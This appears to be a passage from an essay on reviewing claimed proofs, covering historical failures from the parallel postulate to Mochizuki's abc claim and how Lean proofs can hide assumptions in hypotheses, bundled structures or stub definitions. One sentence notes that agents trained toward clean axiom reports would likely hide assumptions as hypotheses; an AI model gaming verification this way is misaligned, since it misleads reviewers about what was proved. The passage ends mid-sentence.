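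The altered setting can be as small as a single object. Suppose an agent claims that if a relation is symmetric and transitive, then everything is related to itself. The agent takes any a, picks some b that a is related to, infers by symmetry that b is related to a, and concludes by transitivity that a is related to a. In a world with one object that isn't related to anything, including itself, the relation is symmetric and transitive because no case violates either rule, but the conclusion is false. The proof fails at the step that picks b, which relies on the hidden assumption that everything is related to something.

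Suppose an agent claims to prove Goldbach's conjecture by counting. Near a large number n, roughly one number in every log n is prime, so there should be about n/(log n)² ways to write n as a sum of two primes. This count grows without limit, so the agent concludes that every large even n can be written this way.

To test this, the reviewer can keep only the primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17. These make up about half of the primes, so the estimate falls to about a quarter of its previous value and still grows without limit. The argument would then prove something false, because the sum of two such primes always leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4 and so is never a multiple of 4.

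The agent might reply that the real primes are spread evenly over the possible remainders, and add that to the proof. The reviewer can then try a subtler change. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a million is the sum of two primes in 5,402 ways. Deleting one prime from each of those pairs removes at most 7% of the primes, and no two of the remaining primes sum to a million. The reviewer can do the same for ten million, a hundred million and so on. The deleted share shrinks towards zero, so the remaining primes have essentially the same density and spread over remainders as before, yet infinitely many even numbers are not sums of two of them. An argument that uses only density and remainders therefore cannot prove Goldbach's conjecture for all large even numbers. This construction is a small proof barrier that the reviewer can also use to test later proofs of this kind.

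Number theorists had a test of this kind for the Riemann hypothesis. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn studied a function with a symmetry much like that of the Riemann zeta function. It has zeros off the line where the hypothesis places those of zeta. Unlike zeta, it isn't a product over the primes. An argument for the hypothesis that used only the symmetry would also apply to this function, for which the conclusion is false. The proof by Alpöge and Claude doesn't appear to have this fault, because its central estimate concerns sums over primes.

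A reviewer who can't find an altered setting has learned little about the proof, since a suitable one may exist but be hard to build. Even a partial attempt can help, because the reviewer has to list the facts that the proof uses. An author who replies to a proposed setting should name a fact that holds in the original setting and fails in the altered one, then point to the step that uses it. If the only such fact is the conclusion itself, or something equivalent to it, the argument is circular.

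## How past claimed proofs failed and what exposed them

For about two thousand years, mathematicians who tried to prove Euclid's parallel postulate kept assuming something equivalent to it. Their other steps were usually sound. Later claimed proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, P ≠ NP and the abc conjecture also depended on a single unproved step, though the strength of that step varied.

### The parallel postulate

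Under Euclid's parallel postulate, if a line crosses two others and the interior angles on one side of it add up to less than 180°, the two lines meet on that side when extended far enough. Euclid's other postulates are short and concern things one can draw, such as a circle with a given centre and radius. This one is about what happens arbitrarily far away, and many of Euclid's readers thought it should be a theorem.

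Proclus, a fifth-century Greek philosopher, found a fault in an earlier proof by Ptolemy and then offered his own. He took two parallel lines and a third line that crosses one of them. As the third line extends from the crossing, its distance from the line it crossed grows without limit. Proclus assumed that the distance between the parallels stays bounded, so he concluded that the third line must eventually cross the second parallel too, which gives Euclid's postulate. But "parallel" only means that two lines never meet, and Euclid's other postulates don't imply that the distance between them stays bounded.

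John Wallis, in an Oxford lecture of 1663, assumed that any triangle has copies of every size with the same angles. Suppose lines a and b leave the ends A and B of a segment on the same side of it, at interior angles α and β that add up to less than 180°. Wallis had to show that they meet, and a proof along his lines runs as follows:

1. Choose any point P on a, on the side where the lines should meet. Slide b along the segment until it passes through A, keeping its angle β. Since α is less than 180° − β, the point P now lies on the same side of b as B does.
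2. Move b back very slightly towards B. P is still on B's side of it, but A is now on the other side, so b crosses a somewhere between A and P.
3. The segment, a and the shifted b now form a small triangle with angles α and β at its base.
4. By assumption, a triangle with the same angles stands on the full base AB. Its other two sides leave A and B at angles α and β, so they lie along a and the original b, which meet at its third corner.

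The converse is just as short. Assume Euclid's postulate, take any triangle with angles α, β and γ, and choose a new base of any length:

1. Draw lines from the two ends of the new base at angles α and β, on the same side.
2. Euclid proves without the postulate that any two angles of a triangle add up to less than 180°. The postulate therefore makes the two lines meet, which gives a triangle.
3. The postulate also implies that the angles of every triangle add up to 180°, so the third angle is γ.

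Both derivations really use the statement they start from, so Wallis's assumption and Euclid's postulate are equivalent in the useful sense. Wallis stated his assumption openly and defended it by pointing out that Euclid already allows circles of any size. His result was conditional on it. In 1733 the Italian Jesuit Girolamo Saccheri, who examined the attempts of both Proclus and Wallis, observed that Wallis needed only one pair of triangles with the same angles and different sizes. That assumption is still equivalent to the postulate, though it looks much weaker.

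Saccheri's own attempt was better but also failed. He assumed that the parallel postulate was false and looked for a contradiction. After many pages of correct deductions, he rejected the assumption because it conflicted with what he took to be the nature of the straight line, but he had not shown that it contradicted any axiom.

Adrien-Marie Legendre kept revising his attempts to prove the parallel postulate through many editions of a geometry textbook that first appeared in 1794. He proved correctly, without the postulate, that the angles of a triangle never add up to more than 180°. He still had to show that they never add up to less. Suppose the angles of some triangle ABC fall short of 180° by 1°, and let A be its smallest angle, which must be under 60°. Legendre rotated a copy of the triangle by half a turn about the midpoint of BC, which put the copy of A at a point D inside the angle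 at A. He then drew a line through D that met both sides of that angle, extended as far as necessary. This gives a larger triangle made of four smaller ones, two of which fall short by 1° each. The angles at the three points where the smaller triangles meet along its sides account for 3 × 180°, so the large triangle falls short by at least 2°. Repeating the construction eight times would give a shortfall of at least 256°, which is impossible because no triangle can fall short by more than 180°.

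The doubling is correct, but to draw the line through D, Legendre assumed that through any point inside an angle of less than 60° one can draw a line that meets both sides. With Euclid's postulate, the line through the point perpendicular to the angle's bisector does this. Without the postulate, it may be that no line through the point meets both sides. Readers can easily miss the assumption because it looks like a routine instruction for drawing a figure.

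#### What the models proved

Nikolai Lobachevsky in 1829 and János Bolyai in 1832 published a geometry, now called hyperbolic, in which Euclid's parallel postulate is false. They found no contradiction in it but could not rule one out. Eugenio Beltrami did rule one out in 1868 by building hyperbolic geometry inside ordinary geometry, so that any contradiction in hyperbolic geometry would also be a contradiction in ordinary geometry.

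In the simplest version of the model, the "plane" is the inside of a disc and the "lines" are its chords without their endpoints. Two points still lie on exactly one line. Distance has a new definition. If P and Q lie in that order on a chord from X to Y, the distance between them is

½ log((XQ × PY) / (XP × QY)),

with ordinary lengths on the right. In a disc of radius 1, a point 90% of the way from the centre to the edge is about 1.5 units from the centre. At 99% it is about 2.6 units away, and at 99.9% about 3.8. A traveller never reaches the edge, so every line is infinitely long. With a suitable definition of angle, all of Euclid's other axioms hold. The parallel postulate does not, because through any point off a chord there are infinitely many other chords that never meet it.

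A proof of the postulate from the other axioms would apply to the disc, where the postulate is false. So every claimed proof contains either a wrong step or a premise that fails in the disc. Legendre's premise fails when the sides of the angle are two radii. If a point lies between the edge of the disc and the chord that joins the radii's outer ends, no chord through that point meets both radii. Proclus's premise fails because lines in the disc that never meet get farther apart without limit in at least one direction. Wallis's fails because the angles of a triangle determine its size in hyperbolic geometry.

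These premises were equivalent to the postulate, not just strong enough to imply it, because adding the parallel postulate to a complete modern axiom system determines the plane entirely, apart from the choice of a unit of length. Everything true of the ordinary plane then follows, so any premise that is true there and implies the postulate is also implied by it. The geometers were all reasoning about the ordinary plane, where their premises were true, so studying that plane more closely would never have revealed the fault.

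### Lamé and unique factorisation

On 1 March 1847 Gabriel Lamé told the Paris Academy of Sciences that he had proved Fermat's Last Theorem. For an odd exponent n, he split the left side of xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ into factors:

xⁿ + yⁿ = (x + y)(x + ζy)(x + ζ²y) … (x + ζⁿ⁻¹y),

where ζ is a complex number other than 1 whose nth power is 1. The product of these factors is zⁿ. Lamé argued that once any common divisor is taken out, each factor must itself be an nth power. From this he obtained a smaller solution, then a smaller one still, and so on for ever, which is impossible for whole numbers.

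The inference about powers is correct for ordinary whole numbers. If two positive numbers have no common factor and their product is a square, as with 4 × 9 = 36, then each is a square. This is because every prime occurs an even number of times in the product, and all its occurrences come from one of the two numbers. This reasoning assumes that a number breaks into primes in only one way.

Numbers of the form a + b√−5, with a and b whole, show how that can fail. Here

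3 × 3 = 9 = (2 + √−5)(2 − √−5).

The norm of a + b√−5 is a² + 5b², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. The numbers 3, 2 + √−5 and 2 − √−5 all have norm 9. Breaking any of them up would require a factor of norm 3, but a² + 5b² is never 3 for integers a and b. So 9 has two different factorisations, 3 · 3 and (2 + √−5)(2 − √−5), into numbers that do not break up further. Lamé's inference also fails here. The numbers 2 + √−5 and 2 − √−5 have no common factor except ±1, and their product is 3², but neither is a square or minus a square, because the number being squared would also need norm 3.

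Joseph Liouville raised the question at the same meeting. Lamé had credited him with suggesting the use of complex numbers, and Liouville replied that the idea was fairly obvious and that someone still had to show that factorisation into primes was unique in these new systems. He didn't know whether it was, but he saw that the proof depended on it. Augustin-Louis Cauchy thought the approach promising, and he and Lamé spent weeks on it. On 24 May, twelve weeks after the announcement, Liouville read out a letter from Ernst Kummer in Breslau, who had published a paper three years earlier showing that unique factorisation fails in some of the systems Lamé needed. Among prime exponents, the first failure is at n = 23.

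Lamé's assumption is false when taken for all exponents, while Fermat's Last Theorem is true, so the two are not equivalent. A reviewer would have done better to ask whether anyone had proved the assumption and whether it held in small examples than to ask only whether it was as hard as the conclusion.

Kummer also showed how much of the argument could be saved. He introduced "ideal numbers", which restore unique factorisation, and found a condition on a prime exponent under which a version of the inference about powers still works. Every odd prime below 100 meets this condition except 37, 59 and 67, so Kummer had proved Fermat's Last Theorem for all the other odd primes in that range. The general theorem needed a quite different approach, using elliptic curves. In September 2026 Anthropic formalised a complete proof in Lean with one of its internal models, and according to Xena's *FLT* (2026)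 that proof follows a 1995 exposition of the argument by Wiles and Taylor.

### Deolalikar's proof that P ≠ NP

On 6 August 2010, Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, sent a group of experts a manuscript of about a hundred pages that claimed to resolve the P versus NP problem. It reached the web within two days. Stephen Cook, who first formally posed the problem, called it a relatively serious attempt, which prompted one of the first large public reviews of a proof. Complexity theorists, logicians, physicists and mathematicians, including Terence Tao, worked through it in the comments on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog and collected the objections on a shared wiki.

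The argument combined logic with statistical physics. It concerned k-SAT, the problem of satisfying many conditions at once when each involves k true-or-false variables. Physicists had studied how the set of solutions changes as random conditions are added. At first, one can get from any solution to any other by changing a few variables at a time, with every step also a solution. Past a certain density of conditions, for large enough k, the solutions break into a huge number of clusters that lie far apart. Deolalikar argued that a problem with an efficient algorithm must have a solution space with a simple description, and that k-SAT's solution space has no such description in the clustered phase.

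Within days, reviewers asked whether clustering would separate k-SAT from similar problems that are easy. The best test case was XORSAT, in which each condition fixes whether the number of true variables in a small group is odd or even. If an odd number of x, y and z are true, and an even number of x, y and w, then exactly one of z and w is true. Combining conditions in this way eliminates variables one at a time, so a program can solve a system with n variables in roughly n³ steps. But random XORSAT also has clusters. With three variables in each condition, they appear at about 0.82 conditions per variable, and solutions disappear at about 0.92. An argument based on clustering alone would therefore prove that XORSAT is hard, which is false.

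The complexity theorist Ryan Williams raised a more general version of this objection, and a simple construction supports it. Given a formula and one of its solutions, we can swap each variable that the solution makes false with its negation throughout the formula. The new formula is true when every variable is true. Its solution space has the same shape as before, with the same distances between solutions, but a program can solve every formula prepared this way by answering "all true". The shape of a solution space alone therefore can't determine whether solutions are hard to find.

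Neil Immerman, an expert on the logic that Deolalikar used, found a separate fault. The properties that efficient programs can check are exactly those expressible in a certain logic, if the input comes with an ordering. In a letter that Lipton posted on 12 August, Immerman explained that the manuscript dealt with a much weaker fragment of that logic, so even if everything else had worked, the result would not have covered all efficient programs.

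Two serious objections appeared less than a week after the first emails. Deolalikar produced revised drafts but never published a corrected proof. The proof's key assumption was that a scattered solution space rules out an efficient algorithm. This is false in general, because XORSAT has a scattered solution space and an efficient algorithm. The assumption is harder to refute if it is restricted to k-SAT, but then it is almost the same as assuming that k-SAT has no efficient algorithm, from which P ≠ NP follows in one line.

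Raising the XORSAT objection required no expertise in the most technical parts of the manuscript. The same sort of test refuted Blum's proof seven years later.

### Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture

The abc conjecture compares two quantities for positive whole numbers a, b and c with a + b = c and no common factor. One is c, and the other is the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 1 + 8 = 9, the primes are 2 and 3, so c is 9 and the product is 6. The conjecture is that for any ε > 0, c exceeds the product raised to the power 1 + ε in only finitely many cases.

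In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki released four papers that derive the abc conjecture from a new theory, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). Project LANA (2026), a team of mathematicians trying to check the theory in Lean, described the strategy in an interim report. The aim is to bound the height h of an elliptic curve, a measure of how complicated the curve is. Suppose one can show that Nh ≤ h + C for some whole number N ≥ 2 and a fairly small constant C. Then h ≤ C/(N − 1), and a bound of this kind leads to the conjecture. Curves with a certain special structure satisfy such an inequality for well-understood reasons, but hardly any curves have that structure.

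Mochizuki tries to do without it by taking two copies of the arithmetic around the curve and linking them so that the Nth power of a number in one copy corresponds to the number itself in the other. The link preserves multiplication but not addition. When N = 2, for instance, 1 + 1 = 2, but 1² + 1² is not 2². Only what can be expressed without addition can be carried across.

A weak link between two mathematical systems can still carry some information. Project LANA gives a toy example using the integers and the polynomials whose coefficients are remainders after division by 3. Each system has infinitely many primes, and every nonzero element is a product of primes, up to a plus or minus sign. The primes of one system can therefore be matched with those of the other so that products correspond to products. This matching doesn't preserve sums, but it does preserve greatest common divisors,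 because they depend only on prime factorizations. The dispute is about whether Mochizuki's link carries the information that his proof needs.

#### The 2018 objection

In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture with him and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix concluded that there was no proof, and set out their objection that summer in *Why abc is still a conjecture*. The objection concerns Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, an inequality that Mochizuki derives from Theorem 3.11.

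Let Q/6 be approximately the height of the curve, let D measure the number field over which it is defined, and let ℓ be a large prime chosen to suit the curve. Leaving out error terms, Mochizuki's inequality amounts to

−Q/2ℓ ≤ the average of (jD − j²Q/2ℓ) for j = 1, 2, …, (ℓ − 1)/2.

For ℓ = 101 there are fifty values of j. Their average is 25.5, and the average of their squares is 858.5. The inequality becomes −Q/202 ≤ 25.5D − 858.5Q/202, which rearranges to Q/6 ≤ 1.0012D, a strong bound on the height. But Scholze and Stix argue that Mochizuki's reasoning supports only a version without the factor j². The inequality is then −Q/202 ≤ 25.5D − Q/202. The Q terms cancel, leaving 0 ≤ D, which Scholze and Stix call "essentially free of content".

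Scholze and Stix trace the loss of j² to the several copies of the real number line on which the proof measures size. If a reader identifies these copies with one another, there are two routes between them. For ℓ = 101, one route multiplies lengths by 858.5 and the other leaves them unchanged. Making the identifications consistent requires either dropping the squares or allowing an error of about that size, and either choice makes the bound useless. Scholze and Stix admitted to "certain radical simplifications", such as treating identical copies of an object as one object. They said that Mochizuki had not been able to convince them during the week that these simplifications were illegitimate.

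#### Mochizuki's reply

In *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTCH)*, Mochizuki (2018) replied to an earlier draft that Scholze and Stix had refuted a different argument. He said the loop of identifications never occurs in his proof and appears only after someone merges the two copies of arithmetic that the theory keeps apart. In his account, the proof places objects from both sides in a common container, which introduces some specified uncertainty about where they lie, and then measures them all with a single notion of volume, so there are no separate number lines to reconcile. He also objected that the draft never mentions several of the notions this construction depends on.

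Mochizuki is logically right that a contradiction in a simplified version of an argument counts against the original only if the simplification is harmless. Scholze and Stix gave reasons to think theirs was, but no proof. Still, showing that critics misdescribed a gap doesn't fill it. Many specialists tried to follow the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 and could not, so someone still has to write it out in a form they can follow.

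A journal published by Mochizuki's institute accepted the papers in 2020 and printed them in 2021, but this did little to settle the dispute. In 2023 the businessman Nobuo Kawakami offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper demonstrating an essential defect in the theory. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, takes a position between the two camps. He holds that arithmetic comes in many distinct versions, as Mochizuki surmised, but that the theorem Mochizuki relies on gives no quantitative way to exhibit them. He proposes his own theory to supply one.

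#### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Project LANA began preparing in 2023 and went public in March 2026. The team includes Hoshi, a specialist in the theory, and Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, who had led the Lean formalisation of a difficult theorem of Scholze's. In a series of week-long meetings, they repeatedly met the same obstacle, which they came to call the wall. They stated it precisely in February 2026. The proof has two ways of identifying one copy of the number line with another. One comes directly from the curve and the other from Mochizuki's long reconstruction, which involves a choice of data. The team needs to show that the two identifications are equal for some suitable choice.

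In his third paper, Mochizuki calls these "two tautologically equivalent ways to compute" the same volume. He supports this by citing the property that an object built during the reconstruction is "linked" to the object it started from. Project LANA points out that if "linked" only means isomorphic, the property is vacuous, because any two objects of this type are isomorphic. The team asks for a definition precise enough to put into Lean. A reviewer mapping the argument would want to examine both phrases, because each asserts the disputed sameness without a proof that the team could reconstruct.

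The interim report of July 2026 gives no final verdict, but it is more favourable to Mochizuki on the 2018 objection than many mathematicians had expected. The team agree that the two routes round the loop give different answers and that repairing this would ruin the bound. In their reading, however, the intended proof compares two quantities on the same side of the link and never goes round the loop. They call the equality this reading needs "not manifestly false" but have no proof of it. Many members think the original paper contains no proof that anyone could formalise, although the team could not agree on this.

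Readers have drawn opposite conclusions. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia who describes his opinion as a non-expert's, concluded that the LANA team had found a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix had located it, and that the journal's refereeing had failed. A commenter on Woit's *Various and Sundry* (2026) replied that the team's report rejects Scholze and Stix's reason for thinking the proof can't work. In ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026), Kiran Kedlaya, a number theorist on the team, attributed the apparent inconsistency of 2018 to a miscommunication and called the status of the theory unresolved. Scholze and Stix and the LANA team both place the problem between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12 and connect it with identifying copies of the number line, but they disagree about whether the missing step is beyond repair or only unproved.

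The team believe that a proof of the equality would give Corollary 3.12, and therefore the abc conjecture. If so, the equality is at least as strong as the conjecture, given the rest of the theory. Nobody has derived the equality from the conjecture or shown that it is false. On the team's account, the published argument is for now conditional on the equality, but does not state this condition.

Mochizuki doesn't accept this. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026), a progress report from April, says that the logic of the disputed part is simple and that Lean is mainly useful for communicating it to people who have misread it. He plans to formalise the theory in five stages, beginning with the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. By his account in that report, his group was in the early "skeletal" portion of the first stage. His side has exchanged code with Topaz, which is progress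 after years of talking past each other. According to Project LANA, though, that code still contains many black boxes, or parts it assumes without proof. A skeleton can compile even if one of those parts contains the disputed equality, so compiling doesn't show that the equality has been proved.

A detailed public objection to Mochizuki's claimed proof took six years to appear, and almost fourteen years passed before anyone stated the missing step in a form that a machine could check. Deolalikar's critics needed only days because they could test his argument on an easy problem from a neighbouring field. Mochizuki's readers first had to learn a large private vocabulary, and they could not test his argument in a simple setting where its conclusion was false, because none was available.

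### Ordinary errors, and the cases compared

These cases are famous partly because their hidden assumptions are interesting, so they can't indicate how common the fault is. Many failed proofs contain an ordinary error, such as the sign error that led OpenAI to retract three papers. Xena notes that none of the three was among the roughly 45% of that release that came with Lean code. Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also had a serious error, which he needed Taylor's help to repair before publishing a complete proof in 1995 (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*). The error was a failed step in a strategy that worked, and the proof had not assumed the theorem. No one seems to have counted how many failed proofs contain ordinary errors and how many contain hidden assumptions of this kind.

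| Claimed proof | Key assumption | Strength compared with the conclusion | What exposed it, and when | Test that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proclus, parallel postulate | Parallel lines stay a bounded distance apart | Equivalent | Critics including Saccheri, some 1,300 years later | Replace "parallel" with its definition, "never meeting" |
| Wallis, parallel postulate | Triangles have copies of every size | Equivalent | Wallis stated it himself | Derive the assumption from the postulate |
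| Legendre, parallel postulate | A line through any point inside a small angle can meet both sides | Equivalent | Models of hyperbolic geometry, from 1868 | Ask for a proof that each line drawn exists |
| Lamé, Fermat's Last Theorem | Factorisation into primes is unique | False for some exponents | Liouville the same day; Kummer's letter after 12 weeks | Check a cited fact in the exact setting where the proof uses it |
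| Deolalikar, P ≠ NP | A scattered solution space rules out an efficient algorithm | False in general; for k-SAT, it gives P ≠ NP at once | Online reviewers, within a week | Run the argument on an easy problem such as XORSAT |
| Mochizuki, abc conjecture (disputed) | Two ways of identifying copies of the number line agree | At least as strong, on Project LANA's account; not known to be true or false | Scholze and Stix after 6 years; a precise statement after almost 14 | Write the claimed sameness as a formal statement and ask for its proof |

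## What a proof assistant catches and what it lets through

Anyone formalizing the disputed step of Mochizuki's argument in Lean has to prove it or state it as an assumption, since Lean's kernel won't accept a step just because it is said to be well known. A reviewer can therefore learn a great deal from a finished Lean proof. But authors can state an assumption in several places, and Lean's report on unproved steps covers only some of them.

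### What a finished proof guarantees

Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A Lean development is a sequence of definitions and theorems, each of which may use only earlier ones. Nikolaou points out that this makes literal circularity impossible. A proof by induction resembles circularity because it may use the theorem for smaller numbers to prove it for n, but Lean accepts such a proof only if the induction is genuine.

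The textbook proof that sin x / x tends to 1 as x tends to 0 applies L'Hôpital's rule, which requires the derivative of sine, but the textbook proves that derivative formula using the same limit. Anyone who entered both proofs in Lean would find that neither theorem can be proved first. Most users would never notice the cycle, though, because Mathlib defines sine through the exponential series and already contains its derivative. The L'Hôpital proof therefore compiles and isn't circular in Lean, but a reviewer can't conclude from this that the textbook version isn't circular.

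An author can still leave a step unproved by writing `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts with a warning, or by declaring the step an axiom. The command `#print axioms` lists everything of this kind that a theorem depends on, however indirectly. A normal list has three entries:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.
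- `Quot.sound`: one can treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction.

Mathematicians accept all three, and Mathlib uses them everywhere. Nikolaou found that all 19 Lean proofs relied on them, including a proof of the school formula for 1 + 2 + … + n. A reviewer should look for a fourth entry.

If the formal statement is right and the list contains only these three, no unproved assumption remains in that theorem. Software flaws have let false proofs pass, as Paulson recounts in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). Lean now comes with several independent checkers for this reason, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026).

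A reviewer of research agents wants this guarantee because an agent that relies on the three-colouring claim can't produce a Lean theorem that states just P ≠ NP and has a clean axiom report. But the guarantee holds only if the formal statement is right, which the kernel doesn't check.

### Robin's inequality as a hypothesis

The following file derives the Riemann hypothesis from Robin's inequality, the bound on divisor sums that is equivalent to it.

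```
import Mathlib

def RobinInequality : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 5040 < n →
    (∑ d ∈ n.divisors, (d : ℝ)) <
      Real.exp Real.eulerMascheroniConstant * n * Real.log (Real.log n)

theorem rh_of_robin
    (robin_1984 : RobinInequality → RiemannHypothesis)
    (bound : RobinInequality) :
    RiemannHypothesis :=
  robin_1984 bound

#print axioms rh_of_robin
```

The definition states the inequality. In the theorem, everything before the last colon is a hypothesis, and everything after it is the conclusion. The hypothesis `robin_1984` is the half of Robin's theorem that the argument needs, and `bound` is the inequality itself, which was an open problem until November 2026. The proof, on the last line, applies `robin_1984` to `bound`. A more serious version would prove `robin_1984` in full, but `bound` would still be a hypothesis.

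The axiom report for this theorem lists only the three standard axioms. This is correct, because the report covers what the proof relies on beyond the theorem's statement, and the inequality is part of that statement. Someone who reads only the theorem's name, its last line and the axiom report will think the file proves the Riemann hypothesis.

The same assumption gives different reports depending on where the author puts it:

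| Where the author puts the inequality | What the report adds to the standard axioms |
|---|---|
| In a hypothesis of the theorem | Nothing |
| In a bundle of "data" that the theorem takes as input | Nothing |
| In a declared axiom called `robin_bound` | `robin_bound` |
| In a lemma whose proof is `sorry` | `sorryAx` |

Declared axioms are the easiest unproved assumptions to find, even though they look like the most serious. Training agents to produce a clean axiom report would probably lead them to state their assumptions as hypotheses instead.

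An assumption bundled into a structure is the hardest to spot. An author can define a structure called `AnalyticData` with a dozen harmless fields and the inequality as the thirteenth. The theorem then begins with `(D : AnalyticData)`, which looks like routine setup. A reviewer can use Lean to print the theorem's complete statement and the definition of every structure in it, then read the fields.

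Most hypotheses in mathematics are harmless. A useful test is to ask the author for an example that satisfies all of a theorem's hypotheses. For a theorem about even numbers above 2, the number 4 works. For `rh_of_robin`, the only way to satisfy `bound` is to prove Robin's inequality. The test also exposes contradictory hypotheses, from which anything follows. Such faults are common enough to worry about. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！* (梦晨, 2026), a Chinese news report, mentions an audit of five widely used sets of Lean problems that produced 4,833 findings, including empty theorems and unsound axioms, all of which had passed the machine check.

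Some authors disclose their hypotheses but understate them. *The Conditional Architecture of the 26-Dimensional Descent* (2026), written with the help of several AI systems, announces a "formally verified reduction" of the Riemann hypothesis to "three standard parameters in harmonic analysis". The title includes the word "conditional", and a hypothesis in Lean is a parameter, but a reader could easily take "parameter" to mean a number to adjust, when it may be a statement that someone still has to prove.

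### Definitions that make the goal easy

A definition can also contain an assumption. Lean users have seen this in amateur proofs of the Riemann hypothesis posted in the community's chat. In *MENTA v6* (2025), a newcomer announced a Lean proof that a certain condition is equivalent to the hypothesis, "verified without sorry". Five minutes later, a reviewer pointed to a Spanish comment in the code that described its zeta function as a stub, a placeholder for a definition the author has yet to write.

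A stub definition can make a theorem about the zeta function worthless. If the stub sets zeta(s) equal to 1 for every s, the function has no zeros, so the claim that all its zeros lie on the critical line is vacuously true, and Lean accepts a two-line proof. A search for `sorry`, extra axioms or added hypotheses would find nothing.

Reviewers can catch this by checking whether easy facts hold under the new definition. The real zeta function equals π²/6 at s = 2 and 0 at s = −2, and the stub gets both wrong. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) describes Theo, a team of AI agents that translates research papers into Lean and runs such tests. Whenever a paper needs a concept that Mathlib lacks, the agents write a definition, list well-known facts about the concept and try to prove them. The researchers compare this method to unit testing in programming. A wrong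 definition may still pass the few tests that someone thought of. When Mathlib already has the concept, as it does for zeta, the author should use Mathlib's version or prove that the two agree.

Another thread, *Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2025), describes a more ambitious attempt. Its author reported building a self-adjoint operator, roughly an infinite symmetric matrix, whose spectrum matches the zeros of zeta, again with no `sorry`. The spectrum of a self-adjoint operator consists of real numbers, so if every nontrivial zero has the form ½ + it with t in that spectrum, the Riemann hypothesis follows. Conversely, if the hypothesis holds, the diagonal matrix with the values of t as its diagonal entries is such an operator. The existence of the operator is therefore equivalent to the hypothesis, and all the difficulty is in proving that the spectrum matches the zeros. A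 reviewer can skip the rest of the code until someone points to the theorem that proves this for Mathlib's zeta function.

*Request build/review* (2025) presents another attempt, advertised with "No new axioms, no sorries", and asks for feedback on a theorem whose long name includes "from_offZerosAssignmentStatement". The name suggests that the theorem takes a statement about zeros as input, so that statement is the first thing to read.

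These threads take up volunteers' time, and Rute (2025) proposed a remedy in the same chat. For each famous problem, someone would write a short file that states the goal and imports nothing but Mathlib. Anyone with a claimed proof would have to prove exactly that statement, and a program could check that they had. `rh_of_robin` would fail this check because the target has no hypotheses, and the stub would fail because the target uses Mathlib's zeta.

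### When the Lean theorem is not the paper's theorem

Even honest authors publish Lean code that proves something other than the claim in the paper. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who writes the Xena blog, lists four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof, and the first is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. His example is this version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

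A slip that makes a formal statement false is harmless, since nobody can prove the statement and someone would soon notice the error. The dangerous slips make a statement weaker. Adding the condition that s has real part above 1 to a statement of the Riemann hypothesis would leave nothing to prove, because zeta has no zeros there.

Sometimes a reader can see that the Lean code doesn't cover everything the paper claims. Of 290 results in OpenAI's October 2026 release that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. In December OpenAI posted six papers claiming that a space can have the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere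 but a different smooth structure, which would disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the proof that Lean reportedly accepted covers one such space, while the papers make broader claims, including that there are infinitely many. A reader who is told that a paper was checked in Lean therefore still needs to find out which of its theorems were checked.

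Checking the statement can be a large job in itself. The statement of the Hodge conjecture in one public collection relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't have yet. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists every possible building block of finite groups. Its statement uses about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked those for the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional entries on the list.

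Buzzard thinks the best evidence that those definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. The proof does rule out some errors. If the definition of one sporadic group described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad. If the definition of one family on the list took in every simple group, the theorem would be trivial and the proof would still compile.

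### Relative circularity

Lean forbids cycles but allows a milder fault, which Nikolaou calls relative circularity. It occurs when someone proves a theorem by citing a result from the library, and the library had already used the same theorem, or an equivalent, to prove that result. Nikolaou looked for this in 19 Lean proofs of three theorems, namely the infinitude of primes, the irrationality of √2, and the formula for 1 + 2 + … + n. For each theorem, Nikolaou listed by hand the Mathlib statements that trivially imply it, then searched everything each proof depends on for those statements.

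Three of the 19 proofs turned out to rest on a library version of their own theorem. Two of them cite it directly, which is no surprise, since Nikolaou had included them as examples of proof by citation. The other is a proof that there are infinitely many primes from the theorem that

1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + 1/11 + …

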